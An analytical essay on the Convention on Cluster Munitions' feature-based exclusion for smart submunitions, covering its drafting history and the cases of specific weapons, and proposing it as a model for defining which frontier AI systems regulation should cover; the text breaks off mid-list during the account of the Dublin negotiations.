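# Defining covered AI systems by technical features: the smart-submunition exclusion in the Convention on Cluster Munitions as a model

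## Cluster munitions, frontier AI and the ways to define a regulated class

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty, bans a class of weapons that scatter small explosive charges over a wide area. Its drafters defined the class broadly, then excluded any munition that has all of five listed design features. An inspector can check most of those features by examining the weapon, without waiting to see how it performs in war. People who write laws for advanced AI have a similar problem, because they want to regulate the most capable systems, and which systems those are changes from month to month.

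### Cluster munitions and their two harms

A cluster munition is a container, usually an artillery shell, a rocket or an aircraft bomb, that opens in the air and releases smaller explosive weapons called submunitions. A timer or a proximity sensor normally triggers the opening. Fins, a streamer or a small parachute turn each submunition nose-down. Spin and air resistance arm its fuze, and most types explode when they strike a hard surface. *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), gives the example of the Yugoslav Orkan rocket. Each rocket spreads 288 submunitions, each containing 420 small steel balls, over about 20,000 square metres, or nearly three football pitches.

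Armies value the spread because a few shots can hit a column of vehicles, an airfield, or a rocket crew whose exact position they do not know. But it also endangers everyone else inside the footprint. Lawyers call this area effect, meaning harm spread over a wide area instead of confined to one target. Orkan rockets reportedly killed seven civilians and injured 196 in Zagreb in May 1995. In 2007, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić of crimes that included this attack. It found that the rocket, fired from the extreme of its range, could not hit a specific target.

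The other harm comes later, from submunitions that do not explode as intended and remain dangerous where they lie. These are called duds, and the failure rate is the share of submunitions that become duds. Soft ground, a bad angle of impact or parts that have decayed in storage can cause a failure. According to the former head of the UN clearance effort in south Lebanon, citrus trees, banana plants and olive groves there slowed many submunitions so much that the striker hit the detonator with too little force to set it off. A slight movement might then set it off months or years later, when a farmer or a child picks up the submunition.

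The 2006 war in Lebanon is the usual example of the scale of cluster munition use, though the figures are uncertain. The UN clearance centre estimated that Israeli forces had fired between 2.6 and four million submunitions in 34 days of fighting with Hezbollah. Human Rights Watch's *The Impact of Israel’s Use of Cluster Munitions in Lebanon* explains that the centre's staff took a press report of 160,000 artillery shells, assumed that 10 to 20 per cent of them were cluster shells with 88 submunitions each, and added 1,800 rockets with 644 submunitions each. They had no count for the bombs dropped from aircraft. GICHD more cautiously puts the total at perhaps two million or more, and notes that Israel never disclosed it.

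Estimates of the number of duds varied even more. UN officials raised their figure from 350,000 to a million on the basis of Israeli media reports, according to Ynetnews' *UN: Million unexploded cluster bombs could be in Lebanon*. In August 2008, UN News' *Two years on from war in Lebanon, progress on cluster munitions* put the figure at "hundreds of thousands". The estimates depend heavily on the failure rate. The head of the UN centre projected an average of 25 per cent, which would mean a million duds from four million submunitions. Israel put the rate under 10 per cent, which would mean fewer than 400,000. Clearance teams had destroyed 153,755 by December 2008.

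Most people in south Lebanon had fled or taken shelter when the submunitions fell, so the attacks themselves seem to have caused fairly few civilian casualties. Residents then came home to duds, and by January 2008 the UN centre had counted 192 civilian casualties, 20 of them deaths. For 2025, by contrast, Mines Action Canada (2026), presenting that year's *Cluster Munition Monitor*, the annual survey by the campaign against these weapons, reported 946 casualties worldwide from attacks and 117 from remnants, with at least 927 of the total in Ukraine. A weapon can therefore do great damage through one of the two harms and little through the other, and a rule aimed only at duds would not address area effect.

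### The Convention in outline

States adopted the Convention in Dublin on 30 May 2008 and signed it in Oslo that December, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010. Its parties may not use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions under any circumstances, or help anyone else do so. They must also destroy their stockpiles within eight years of joining, clear contaminated land within ten, and assist victims (Convention on Cluster Munitions, *Basic Background Information*, 2026).

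The Convention has 112 parties. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) recorded that Lithuania became the first state to leave when its withdrawal took effect in March 2025, and that Vanuatu's accession that September brought the total from 111 back to 112. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) counts 124 "members", including 12 states that have signed without ratifying. Several of the largest military powers have not joined, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, according to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Cluster Munitions*. Monitors have confirmed no use by any party since it joined. The confirmed users between mid-2025 and mid-2026 were Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the treaty.

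All these obligations depend on the definition of a cluster munition. The treaty text, reproduced in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines it as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It then lists what the term "does not mean", including munitions with the five design features. The treaty's secretariat stresses that these are exclusions from the definition and that the prohibition has no exceptions. A munition on the list is not legally a cluster munition, so a party may build, sell and fire it without breaching the Convention, and negotiators who argued over the list's wording were in effect arguing over which weapons their armies could keep.

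### Frontier AI and why a law needs a boundary

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers adjust these numbers step by step while processing enormous quantities of text, images or other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A laptop that performs a trillion operations a second would need more than 300,000 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest training runs exceed that total. Developers can estimate the figure in advance because they have to reserve the chips, which is partly why some lawmakers already use training compute as a threshold.

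Running the finished model takes further computation, known as inference compute. Using more of it can improve the model's answers, for instance when a developer lets the model work longer on a hard problem.

Training compute measures what went into a model. Researchers test what the model can do through capability evaluations, in which they set it tasks, such as repairing faulty software or finding a security hole in a network, and score the results. Success shows that the model can do a task, but failure is weaker evidence that it cannot, because another tester with better instructions, better tools or more inference compute may get the same model to succeed.

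Frontier AI is general-purpose AI at or near the most capable level of its time. A general-purpose system can write a contract, debug a program and answer questions about chemistry without having been built specifically for any of these jobs. Governments and researchers single out frontier AI because they expect it to cause the gravest harms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists deliberate misuse (for cyberattacks, say), unintended behaviour by the systems, theft of the models, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

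The ordinary meaning of "AI" is too broad to give a legislator a boundary. It covers both an email spam filter and a system that does days of skilled programming on its own, and hardly anybody wants the same audit for both. Because audits and safety tests cost money, a company needs to know whether it has to do them, preferably before it starts a training run. A regulator who accuses the company of skipping them has to be able to prove that they were required. A treaty adds another difficulty, because each government has to accept how the others classify their own companies' systems.

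Even a voluntary scheme has to define which developers it covers. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check the safety and security claims of frontier developers. They recommend a baseline level of audit for frontier AI in general and a more thorough one, with greater access to confidential information, for the companies closest to the state of the art. Someone would therefore have to decide which developers count as frontier developers and which of those are close enough to the state of the art to need the more thorough audit.

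### Four ways to define the class

Lawmakers can define a regulated class by a product's design, its measured performance, its capabilities or effects, or its intended purpose. Weapons law has examples of all four, and the differences are easiest to see there.

A design feature is a property built into a product that an inspector can establish without measuring how the product performs. One of the five features in the Convention is that the munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions. An inspector can check this from the drawings or an opened shell, and two inspectors who disagree can count again. That makes the feature attractive to a drafter, but it is also risky, because the number of submunitions in a shell is only a proxy for the harm the public cares about, which is dead and injured civilians.

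A definition based on measured performance tracks the harm more closely than one based on design features. US Senator Peter Welch's *Statement on Cluster Munitions* (2026) describes a provision of American law that prohibits the sale or transfer of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent. Under this provision, the design doesn't matter if few enough submunitions fail. But somebody has to test them, and the result depends on where and how the tests are run. According to GICHD, the failure rates that manufacturers predict are often much lower than the rates in actual use. The dispute over whether the failure rate in Lebanon was 25 per cent or less than 10 per cent was of this kind, and it took place after the weapons had been fired.

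A capability-based definition covers any system that can do a certain thing, however its makers achieved it. Brundage and colleagues, for example, define frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system that is no more than a year behind the best of its day. This definition directly addresses what worries people, and developers cannot escape it by choosing an unusual design. But an unchanged model can meet the definition one January and fall outside it the next because competitors have improved theirs. Definitions by effect are similar. When Norway launched the negotiations in November 2006, it called for a ban on cluster munitions with "unacceptable humanitarian consequences", which identifies the weapons by what they do to people and leaves open which weapons those are.

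Drafters can also define a regulated class by purpose. The Convention excludes any munition "designed exclusively for an air defence role", regardless of its contents or failure rate. This approach works reasonably well for a specialised weapon whose purpose shapes its whole construction, but poorly for frontier AI, because a general-purpose system has no single purpose and its users keep finding new uses for it.

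The four approaches overlap somewhat. Capability evaluations are measurements, so an AI law based on capability has many of the same problems as a failure-rate test. The word "designed", which occurs throughout the Convention's definition, refers partly to the object and partly to its makers' intent. Most real definitions combine approaches, but it still matters which element decides the hard cases, because that determines what evidence a government must produce and how early it can do so.

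A definition can be over-inclusive, covering things that do not pose the risk it was meant to address, or under-inclusive, leaving out things that do. A ban on every munition that releases smaller objects would be over-inclusive because it would cover shells that scatter smoke or flares, which the Convention's drafters excluded by name. The 1 per cent test is under-inclusive for area effect. A salvo of 12 rockets from the multiple launcher used in Lebanon releases 7,728 submunitions. If exactly 1 per cent of them failed, the weapon would pass, even though the salvo would leave about 77 duds on the ground and set off more than 7,600 explosions across the target area.

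The same rule can be both too broad and too narrow. For example, a training-compute threshold would cover a model trained with a vast amount of computation to little effect, but miss a smaller, more cleverly trained model that could do more damage.

Both errors tend to grow with time, since drafters fit a definition to the products they know and engineers go on to build others. A capability-based definition like the one for frontier AI avoids some of this because its coverage changes with the technology, but nobody can tell from the text alone which systems it will cover next year. A feature list has a more stable meaning, and "fewer than ten submunitions" will mean the same in 2040 as it did in 2008. But the connection between the listed features and the harm may change, and in AI that connection looks especially weak because developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount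 of computation.

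## What Article 2 says and how it sorts real weapons

The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) adopted a definition in Dublin that takes up less than a page. Article 2(2) starts with a broad sentence covering most weapons that scatter explosives. Paragraphs (a) to (c) then list what "cluster munition" does not mean, and paragraph (c) contains the five design features.

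### The broad rule

The opening sentence covers conventional munitions designed to release explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each. It also "includes those explosive submunitions", so the ban applies to them as well as to their container, but not to the gun, launcher or aircraft. The Cluster Munition Coalition, the international campaign against these weapons, explains in *What is a cluster bomb?* that most of these delivery systems can also deliver ammunition that the Convention allows.

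Article 2(3) requires that a submunition work by detonating an explosive charge before, on or after impact. Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, a study for the consultancy Armament Research Services (ARES), shows how this requirement applies to several weapons. The Russian 9M22S rocket ejects about 180 incendiary elements over its target, but they burn without detonating, so the ban does not cover it. The Russian RBK-250 ZAB-2.5 bomb releases 48 incendiary submunitions and comes in three variants, and the ban covers the two that have high-explosive bursting charges. The American CBU-107 drops 3,772 metal rods that contain no explosive, so it is also outside the definition. Even before the exclusions apply, then, the definition leaves out some weapons that affect a wide area.

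Article 2 is slightly circular because it defines an explosive submunition as something that a cluster munition releases, and a cluster munition as something that releases explosive submunitions. Jenzen-Jones avoids this by asking first whether the weapon releases smaller munitions at all, and only then how those work.

Article 1 excludes mines from the Convention, even when a munition scatters them. It also applies the prohibitions on cluster munitions, "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), to explosive bomblets, which are released from dispensers fixed to aircraft.

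### The exclusions by purpose

Paragraph (a) excludes munitions and submunitions designed to dispense flares, smoke, pyrotechnics or chaff (strips of material that confuse radar), as well as munitions designed exclusively for air defence. Paragraph (b) excludes munitions and submunitions designed to produce electrical or electronic effects. Neither paragraph limits number, weight or failure rate. Hulme (2009) reports in *The 2008 Cluster Munitions Convention* that the exclusions for flares, smoke and electronic effects caused no controversy.

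The exclusion for air-defence munitions is harder to apply because it covers only those designed "exclusively" for that role. The Cluster Munition Coalition takes this to mean that the munition can only be used against targets in the air, so a weapon with some use against ground targets falls under the ban. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, pointed to the Starstreak missile, which releases three explosive submunitions, as a possible test case. Starstreak is generally considered an air-defence weapon, but its manufacturer's sales literature also advertised other uses. On the coalition's reading, that literature could help to show that the missile is a cluster munition. Any definition based on purpose has this weakness, because the same missile would be easier to exclude from the ban if its manufacturer had advertised it only for air defence.

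### The five features

Paragraph (c) is the exclusion for smart submunitions, although the drafters did not use that term. It opens with the purpose clause, which lawyers call the chapeau: "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". To qualify, a munition must then have all five of these characteristics:

- (i) it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
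- (ii) each of them weighs more than four kilograms;
- (iii) each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- (iv) each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- (v) each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

In *Breaking New Ground*, Docherty (2009), a lawyer who lobbied states during the negotiations, links the first three requirements to area effect and the last two to duds. The limit on number caps the explosions that one munition can cause. Docherty explains the minimum weight as a barrier to miniaturisation, which would let a container carry and spread more submunitions. Since the number is already capped at nine, the main effect of the minimum weight is probably to prevent very small carriers that each hold nine very small submunitions.

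Feature (iii) depends on the sensors. After the carrier opens, a parachute or small wings steady each submunition. It spins as it falls, so its sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. Depending on the model, the sensors measure heat, radar reflections or the shape of objects, and the submunition compares the readings with stored target profiles. In the Mark II version of BONUS, a Franco-Swedish artillery shell, an object must match both a laser profile and a heat signature, and the submunition rejects anything too high, too low or too wide. If it finds a match, it detonates a charge that folds a metal dish into a slug and drives it through the target's roof at more than two kilometres a second.

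The German SMArt 155 shell shows how much depends on this feature. Jenzen-Jones puts its submunition's search area at 35,000 square metres, larger than the footprint of an Orkan rocket. The area effect is small only because the submunition fires at one object inside that area. Feature (iii) does not require this to be the right object, and according to Jenzen-Jones, older models still in service have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The drafters also left "single target object" undefined.

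Article 2 defines the two safety features. Under Article 2(9), a self-destruction mechanism is an automatic mechanism, built into the munition in addition to the main fuze, that "secures the destruction" of the munition. Under Article 2(10), self-deactivating means making the munition inoperable through "the irreversible exhaustion of a component", such as a battery, that it needs to function. Self-deactivation is a backup for self-destruction. If a submunition finds no target and fails to destroy itself, its battery runs down and its electronics can no longer set off the charge. The explosive is still there, and Jenzen-Jones warns that such a dud is not inherently safe, only less likely to go off if disturbed.

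Criterion (iv) requires the self-destruction mechanism to be electronic. Most smart submunitions have a pyrotechnic one, and only some also have an electronic one. A munition with only the pyrotechnic kind fails the criterion, even if the mechanism works well. Neither (iv) nor (v) sets a maximum failure rate, so an inspector has to establish that the equipment is present and of the right kind.

A munition must meet every criterion to avoid the ban. The coalition gives the example of a munition that has fewer than ten submunitions but is still banned because they are not designed to detect and engage a single target. Ten submunitions are too many, and a submunition of exactly four kilograms is too light. Together with the 20-kilogram ceiling in the broad rule, these limits leave designers a narrow range of one to nine submunitions, each weighing between four and 20 kilograms. The later M999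 and XM1208 artillery shells each carry nine submunitions, the upper limit.

### Exclusion and exemption

Docherty, like the treaty's secretariat, stresses that Article 2(2) contains only exclusions and no exemptions. An exemption would make some types of cluster munition acceptable. Because the article has none, she calls the ban complete as well as absolute. The distinction has practical consequences, even though an army keeps its SMArt 155 shells either way.

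Article 3(6), by comparison, works much like an exemption. It lets a state keep or acquire some cluster munitions to train clearance teams and develop countermeasures, but they remain cluster munitions in law. The state may hold no more than the minimum "absolutely necessary", and every year it must report their type, quantity and lot numbers and what it did with them. A state that owns SMArt 155 shells has no such limit or reporting duty for them under the Convention.

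The exclusion also limits the duties to clear land and assist victims, which cover only the remnants and victims of cluster munitions. A SMArt submunition that fails to explode is therefore not a "cluster munition remnant", and a person it injures is not a "cluster munition victim" in the treaty's sense. A separate 2003 protocol covers explosive remnants of war in general, including such duds, but Docherty considers it comparatively weak, with duties that apply only "where feasible" or to states "in a position to do so".

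Exclusions also had a political advantage over exemptions. Campaigners wanted to stigmatize all cluster munitions, and with an exemption, governments would have agreed in writing that some were acceptable.

### Three weapons and nine questions

Jenzen-Jones turns the definition into a test of nine questions. The first two ask whether a weapon releases submunitions and whether these work by detonating an explosive charge. The next two cover the exclusions in (a) and (b), and the last five the features in (c). He applies the test to five weapons, three of which show how it works. These three are meant mainly for use against armoured vehicles and release explosive submunitions, so the result for each depends on the five features in (c).

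| | SMArt 155 (Germany) | CBU-105 (United States) | RBK-500 SPBE-D (Russia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | artillery shell | aircraft bomb | aircraft bomb |
| Explosive submunitions | 2 | 40 | 15 |
| Weight of each | 6–7 kg | about 3.4 kg | about 17.3 kg |
| Single target object | yes | yes | yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | yes | yes | yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | yes | yes | unconfirmed |
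| Cluster munition under the Convention | no | yes | yes |

The SMArt 155 has all five features and falls outside the ban. (A table in the ARES study gives the weight of its submunition as 36 to 37 kilograms, which is a misprint, since the whole shell weighs 47.3 kilograms and carries two.) BONUS and SADARM, an American shell, also carry two submunitions each and fall outside the ban. In 2009, Docherty named these three as the only existing weapons that the exclusion covered. Hulme was less certain that year, and expected a later review conference of the treaty's members to settle whether the SMArt 155 qualified.

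The CBU-105 does not qualify for the exclusion because it carries too many submunitions and each is about 600 grams too light. Its ten canisters, called BLU-108s, each throw out four of these submunitions, which are spinning warheads called Skeets with infrared and laser sensors. A Skeet that finds no target destroys itself eight seconds after launch or about 15 metres above the ground, and if that fails, its battery is supposed to run out within minutes. The bomb is also guided, and half of those dropped should land within 26 metres of the aim point. Jenzen-Jones judges it the most precisely delivered of the five weapons he examines, but the drafters did not make precision of delivery a criterion.

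The RBK-500 SPBE-D does not qualify for the exclusion because it carries 15 submunitions, and Article 2 requires fewer than ten. Jenzen-Jones could not confirm that the submunitions have an electronic self-deactivating feature, but the weapon would not qualify even if they did.

The one flaw in his test is that the 20-kilogram ceiling from the broad rule comes too late. Question 6 combines it with the four-kilogram minimum from paragraph (c), after the question about the number of submunitions. Someone working through the questions in order would therefore stop at question 5 with a bomb that releases a dozen 25-kilogram submunitions and call it a cluster munition, even though the broad rule does not cover it. The question about the ceiling should come near the beginning.

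Critics whom Jenzen-Jones cites call the limits on number and weight largely arbitrary, because nobody can show that either reduces area effect or the danger from duds. He adds that an army restricted to fewer submunitions per carrier may fire more carriers, with more chances for one to go astray. The criticism seems right about weight, since adding 600 grams to a Skeet is unlikely to make it less dangerous to civilians. It is less convincing about number, because any sensor can misidentify a bus as a troop carrier, and a bomb with 40 sensors has more chances to do so than a shell with two.

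### What counts as the munition

The limit on number depends on agreement about which parts of a weapon count as submunitions, and there is no such agreement for the CBU-105. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 SFW* describes a payload of ten BLU-108 "submunitions" carrying 40 projectiles, known as Skeets. The bomb's manufacturer, Textron, does not regard the Skeets as submunitions either. Neither ten nor 40 meets the requirement of fewer than ten, but the classification also affects whether the broad rule covers the bomb at all. A BLU-108 weighs 29 kilograms, so if the BLU-108s were the submunitions, each would exceed the 20-kilogram ceiling, and the bomb would fall outside the broad rule without needing the exclusion.

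Jenzen-Jones rejects Textron's way of counting because of how Article 2(3) defines an explosive submunition. A Skeet meets the definition because it is released to do its job and works by detonating an explosive charge. The BLU-108 probably does not, because it only uses small explosive bolts to release the Skeets. He concludes that the BLU-108 is itself a cluster munition, carried inside another.

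He then considers a BLU-108 dropped on its own, which some American proposals have examined. It contains four Skeet submunitions, so it meets the limit on number, and it has the sensors and both safety features. It falls under the ban only because the Skeets are too light. If Textron made a Skeet of slightly more than four kilograms, a single BLU-108 would have all five features, and the Convention would no longer cover it.

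Whether the ban covers the bomb with ten of these heavier BLU-108s inside depends on which object counts as the munition. If the bomb is the munition, it contains 40 submunitions and is banned. If each BLU-108 is the munition, the bomb just carries ten lawful weapons. Jenzen-Jones's general position, that the test applies to a munition in its entirety, favours treating the bomb as the munition, which is also the more natural reading of "contains". But an aircraft that carried the ten BLU-108s separately and released them one after another could put the same 40 warheads over the same field, and each canister would pass the test.

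The same submunition can therefore be lawful in one carrier and banned in another. An aircraft bomb carrying ten BONUS submunitions would be a cluster munition, although the shell that normally carries two is not. The Russian 9M55K1 rocket carries five SPBE-D submunitions, which are unlawful in groups of 15, and Jenzen-Jones places the rocket outside the ban. That classification is less secure than he suggests, because the rocket must also have every other feature the exclusion requires, including the electronic self-deactivation that he could not confirm for the bomb that carries 15.

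Article 2(2) also does not limit how many munitions an army fires at once. American gunners in Iraq in 2003 fired 108 SADARM shells, each containing two submunitions, and destroyed 48 vehicles. The exclusion applies to each shell separately, so the total of 216 submunitions is irrelevant.

### Whether the purpose clause is a separate test

Suppose a shell releases nine submunitions with all five features, but their sensors accept any warm object the size of a car. It could destroy nine civilian vehicles scattered over a wide area if fired at a road full of refugees. Or suppose every submunition has the safety features, but one in ten still becomes a dud. Could a government argue that such a shell is a cluster munition because it does not avoid the harms named in the purpose clause?

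On a features-only reading, a munition that meets all five criteria is not a cluster munition, whatever its effects. The Cluster Munition Coalition accepts this, although it had good reason to want a wider ban. Hulme likewise writes that such a weapon "will remain lawful", and none of Jenzen-Jones's nine questions is about effects. The grammar also supports this reading, because the sentence requires the munition to have the characteristics, and the words about avoiding harm explain why it has them. The reading is also more practical. A defence ministry that buys shells to store for 20 years needs to know on the day of purchase whether it may own them. An effects test would make that hard to know, because the drafters did not specify how wide an area effect has to be before it counts, or how many duds are too many, and every kind of explosive weapon leaves some.

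The alternative is an effects reading, on which a weapon must have the five features and also avoid the two harms in practice. Lawyers generally try to give every phrase in a treaty some effect, which counts against a reading where the purpose clause changes no result. They also read treaties in the light of their purpose, and the Convention's preamble states a determination to end the suffering that cluster munitions cause, both when they are used and afterwards. The effects reading would also protect the Convention against a future weapon designed to have all five features and still defeat the Convention's purpose.

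Docherty argues that the "effects-based chapeau" pushes governments to consider a weapon's impact as well as its technical qualities when they decide whether the exclusion covers it. But she calls the five criteria binding requirements, and she does not claim that a weapon that meets all five could still be banned for its effects.

Either side can use another argument about the purpose clause. Article 36's *First steps to new norms on the use of explosive weapons* sets out the argument, which comes from a paper for Landmine Action, another campaign group. The argument is that the Convention signals an intent to prohibit "indiscriminate area effects" and that its definition of a cluster munition shows how to understand the phrase. Campaigners can then use that understanding to interpret the general ban on indiscriminate attacks in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which gives the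 clause influence well beyond cluster munitions. But if the five features show what it means to avoid indiscriminate area effects, a weapon with all five avoids them by definition, and the clause cannot disqualify it.

The features-only reading is stronger, because it is supported by the wording and by the views of people who had no interest in a narrow ban. The purpose clause can still help where a feature is ambiguous. For example, it gives a reason to count the Skeets in the whole bomb instead of in each canister, because the civilians below are exposed to all 40. The attack on the refugees would not become lawful just because the shell passed the test, since the general rules of war still apply to every use of an excluded weapon. But those rules apply to one attack at a time and do not stop anyone from making or stockpiling the shell.

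### Two national versions

Parties have to put the ban into their own criminal law, and two of them treated the purpose clause differently. The Government of Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) lists the five features but omits the clause, so a Canadian court applying the definition as written would have no wording about area effect or duds to interpret. This may be partly because the penalties run to five years in prison and a fine of 500,000 dollars, and a defendant should be able to tell in advance what is a crime. A lawyer could still try to bring the clause in, because the Act's stated purpose is to implement Canada's commitments under the Convention, and a schedule contains the full treaty text.

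Schedule 1 of the United Kingdom's *Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010* reproduces Article 2(2) word for word, including the purpose clause, along with the treaty's definitions of self-destruction and self-deactivation. British courts therefore have to answer the same question as the Convention's interpreters.

The Canadian drafters made other changes that could alter how a weapon is classified. They removed the circularity between the definitions of "cluster munition" and "explosive submunition" by defining the latter as something released from "another conventional munition". The treaty's test is whether a munition "contains" fewer than ten submunitions, while the Canadian test is whether it "is designed to contain" fewer than ten. A shell built for 12 and loaded with nine might therefore pass the treaty's count but would fail Canada's. The drafters also extended the exclusion for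 smart weapons to explosive bomblets. The treaty's definition of a bomblet doesn't state this exclusion, so whether it applies depends on how broadly one reads "mutatis mutandis".

One change in the Canadian definition makes the problem of nested containers worse. A smart submunition heavier than four kilograms is not an "explosive submunition" if it comes from a munition designed to contain fewer than ten of them. A Skeet above that weight would qualify because it would come from a BLU-108, which holds four. Read literally, the Canadian text could then permit the whole bomb with its 40 Skeets, because none of them would count as an explosive submunition.

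## How the negotiators reached the exclusion

For decades, governments that objected to cluster munitions had to raise the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that are unusually cruel or indiscriminate. Its members include the largest producers of cluster munitions and decide by consensus, so any one state could block a ban. In November 2006 Norway bypassed the CCW and invited willing states to Oslo. Three months later, 46 states promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". According to Borrie's *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (2008), a core group of Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru drove the talks that followed, known as the Oslo Process. The talks continued at conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington and ended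 in Dublin in May 2008.

The promise left open which weapons the treaty would ban. It could mean that all cluster munitions cause unacceptable harm, or that only some do and the treaty should ban only those. The negotiators spent much of the next 15 months on this question.

### Two ways to write the ban

One approach was to agree on a test, such as a failure rate or a self-destruct mechanism, and ban only the cluster munitions that did not pass it. In April 2007, for example, Germany presented a draft CCW protocol to phase out munitions that saturate an area and replace them with more advanced weapons.

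The other approach was to define the whole class broadly, ban it, and then let any state that wanted an exclusion argue for one. Campaigners called this "define, ban, then exclude".

Both approaches can ban the same weapons. A treaty could ban only cluster munitions without target sensors, or it could ban all cluster munitions and then exclude those with sensors. The approaches differ in effect when facts are missing or the talks stall. If nobody knows how often a submunition fails, its owner can keep it under the first approach until someone proves it unacceptable, but loses it under the second unless the other states agree to an exclusion.

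Germany presented its draft at an expert meeting that the ICRC held in Montreux. At the same meeting, the head of the UN clearance centre in south Lebanon and Norwegian military scientists presented evidence that submunitions failed far more often than their makers predicted. This badly weakened the case for treating some cluster munitions as acceptable and others not. It helped the campaign for a ban, but it worried Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador in charge of the definition, because he had no obvious place to draw the line if reliability could not separate good munitions from bad ones.

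### From Lima to Vienna

The core group's first text, written for the Lima conference in May 2007, already defined cluster munitions very broadly. Essentially the only explosive submunitions it left out were certain types with target sensors. But Article 1 kept the Oslo phrase about unacceptable harm, so states that hoped to keep their weapons could read the text as banning only some cluster munitions.

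The Cluster Munition Coalition feared that the next draft would give in to those states. On 26 October its coordinator, Thomas Nash, wrote to the core group with help from Richard Moyes of Landmine Action. They argued that a broad definition would make wide exceptions harder to get, because the states seeking them would need better evidence. MacKay chose a broad definition with exceptions, though core-group diplomats later denied that the lobbying had much to do with it. He also had a practical reason, because it was easier to organise a debate about what to include and exclude.

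The Vienna text, which Austria circulated in November, dropped the phrase about unacceptable harm. States would undertake "never under any circumstances" to use or possess cluster munitions, defined as any munitions designed to release explosive submunitions. The words "It does not mean the following" came next, above the letters (a), (b) and (c), each followed by three dots. Delegates called these blanks the "dot, dot, dots". The text also dropped the Lima text's exclusion for weapons with sensors, so a government that owned such weapons now had to argue for it.

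The Vienna conference in December settled the easy cases, such as flares, smoke and chaff. Borrie reports that it filled two of the three blanks and left only (c) open, so states that wanted to keep their explosive submunitions all had to compete to have them excluded under that paragraph.

### What each side wanted

About 15 states, most of them military allies of the United States, became known as the "like-minded". Finland and Japan wanted to keep most of their cluster munitions, while Australia and Canada neither stockpiled nor used them. But the group shared a fear of losing weapons with sensors, which some owned and others hoped to buy, and of legal trouble when their troops fought alongside Americans who still used cluster munitions.

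At the Vienna meeting, France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom argued that accuracy and reliability should decide which munitions were acceptable. They cited the ICRC, which had called for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. The ICRC replied that these words described what was wrong with nearly all existing cluster munitions and were not criteria for exceptions. Before the Wellington conference in February 2008, New Zealand also noted that nobody had proposed an objective way to measure accuracy or reliability.

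In Wellington, the like-minded states pressed for their proposals to go into the draft treaty, and some threatened to leave the process. MacKay put the proposals into a separate compendium instead. The conference's declaration, reproduced in the final document of the Dublin conference, forwarded the draft to Dublin as the "basic proposal" and the compendium as "other relevant proposals". Any state that wanted to change the draft would have to win support for the change in Dublin.

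A much larger group wanted no exclusion for explosive submunitions. Core-group diplomats nicknamed them the "teetotallers". Most were developing countries, and some, such as Laos and Lebanon, had land contaminated by duds. Eight states formally demanded that there be no exclusion in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Proposal by Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Lebanon, Mexico, Palau and Uruguay* (2008), which would have deleted paragraph (c).

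The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008), which covers the debate of 26 May, contains the fullest statement of their case. Jamaica doubted that any cluster munition caused "acceptable" harm. Venezuela said no evidence ruled out the possibility that a munition meeting every criterion could still be indiscriminate. Austria objected that the criteria were abstract and that nobody knew what effects future weapons would have. Iraq, an observer, wanted paragraph (c) deleted because no weapon is completely accurate or reliable.

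Iraq's argument is too broad, since it would justify banning every weapon. Austria's and Venezuela's objections are harder to answer, because the states were about to set a permanent rule for weapons that few people had seen used. Canada answered that the parties could monitor new weapons and amend the treaty by a two-thirds majority. Australia warned that too wide a ban might push armies towards weapons that harmed civilians more. Several of the states that wanted the exclusion deleted had left room for compromise. Lebanon, for instance, said that deletion was not a "red line".

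The United States stayed away and argued for the CCW. In June 2007 its delegate to the CCW, Richard Kidd, called the threat to civilians "episodic" and "manageable", and mentioned only the danger after a conflict, not during attacks. Two days into the Dublin conference, another US official, Stephen Mull, told reporters that no treaty would achieve its humanitarian goal without the major producers and users. He also said that a ban would keep American warships from delivering disaster relief, because most units carried such weapons. Borrie writes that this puzzled delegates, including officials of NATO countries.

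The United States continued to favour splitting the category after the Convention was adopted. In 2011 it backed a CCW protocol that would have permitted cluster munitions produced after 1980 (Global Issues, *U.S. Leads Challenge to Ban on Cluster Munitions*, 2011). The year of manufacture is easy to check, but it has little to do with area effect or duds. The protocol failed, and the United Nations record of the meeting includes the objection that there had "never been a consensus on the text".

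### MacKay's consultations in Dublin

In Dublin the conference president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh of Ireland, asked MacKay to find a definition that the 107 participating states could accept. MacKay held open consultations, which the ICRC, UN agencies and campaigners attended. He circulated papers that broke the proposals into their elements, heard the case for each, and asked its supporters what the weapon would do to civilians. When the claims became too technical, he consulted Colin King, a former British army bomb-disposal expert.

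Four grounds for exclusion were still in play:

- a small number of submunitions in each munition;
- direct fire, meaning that the crew aims the weapon straight at a target;
- a mechanism that destroys or disables a submunition that has not exploded;
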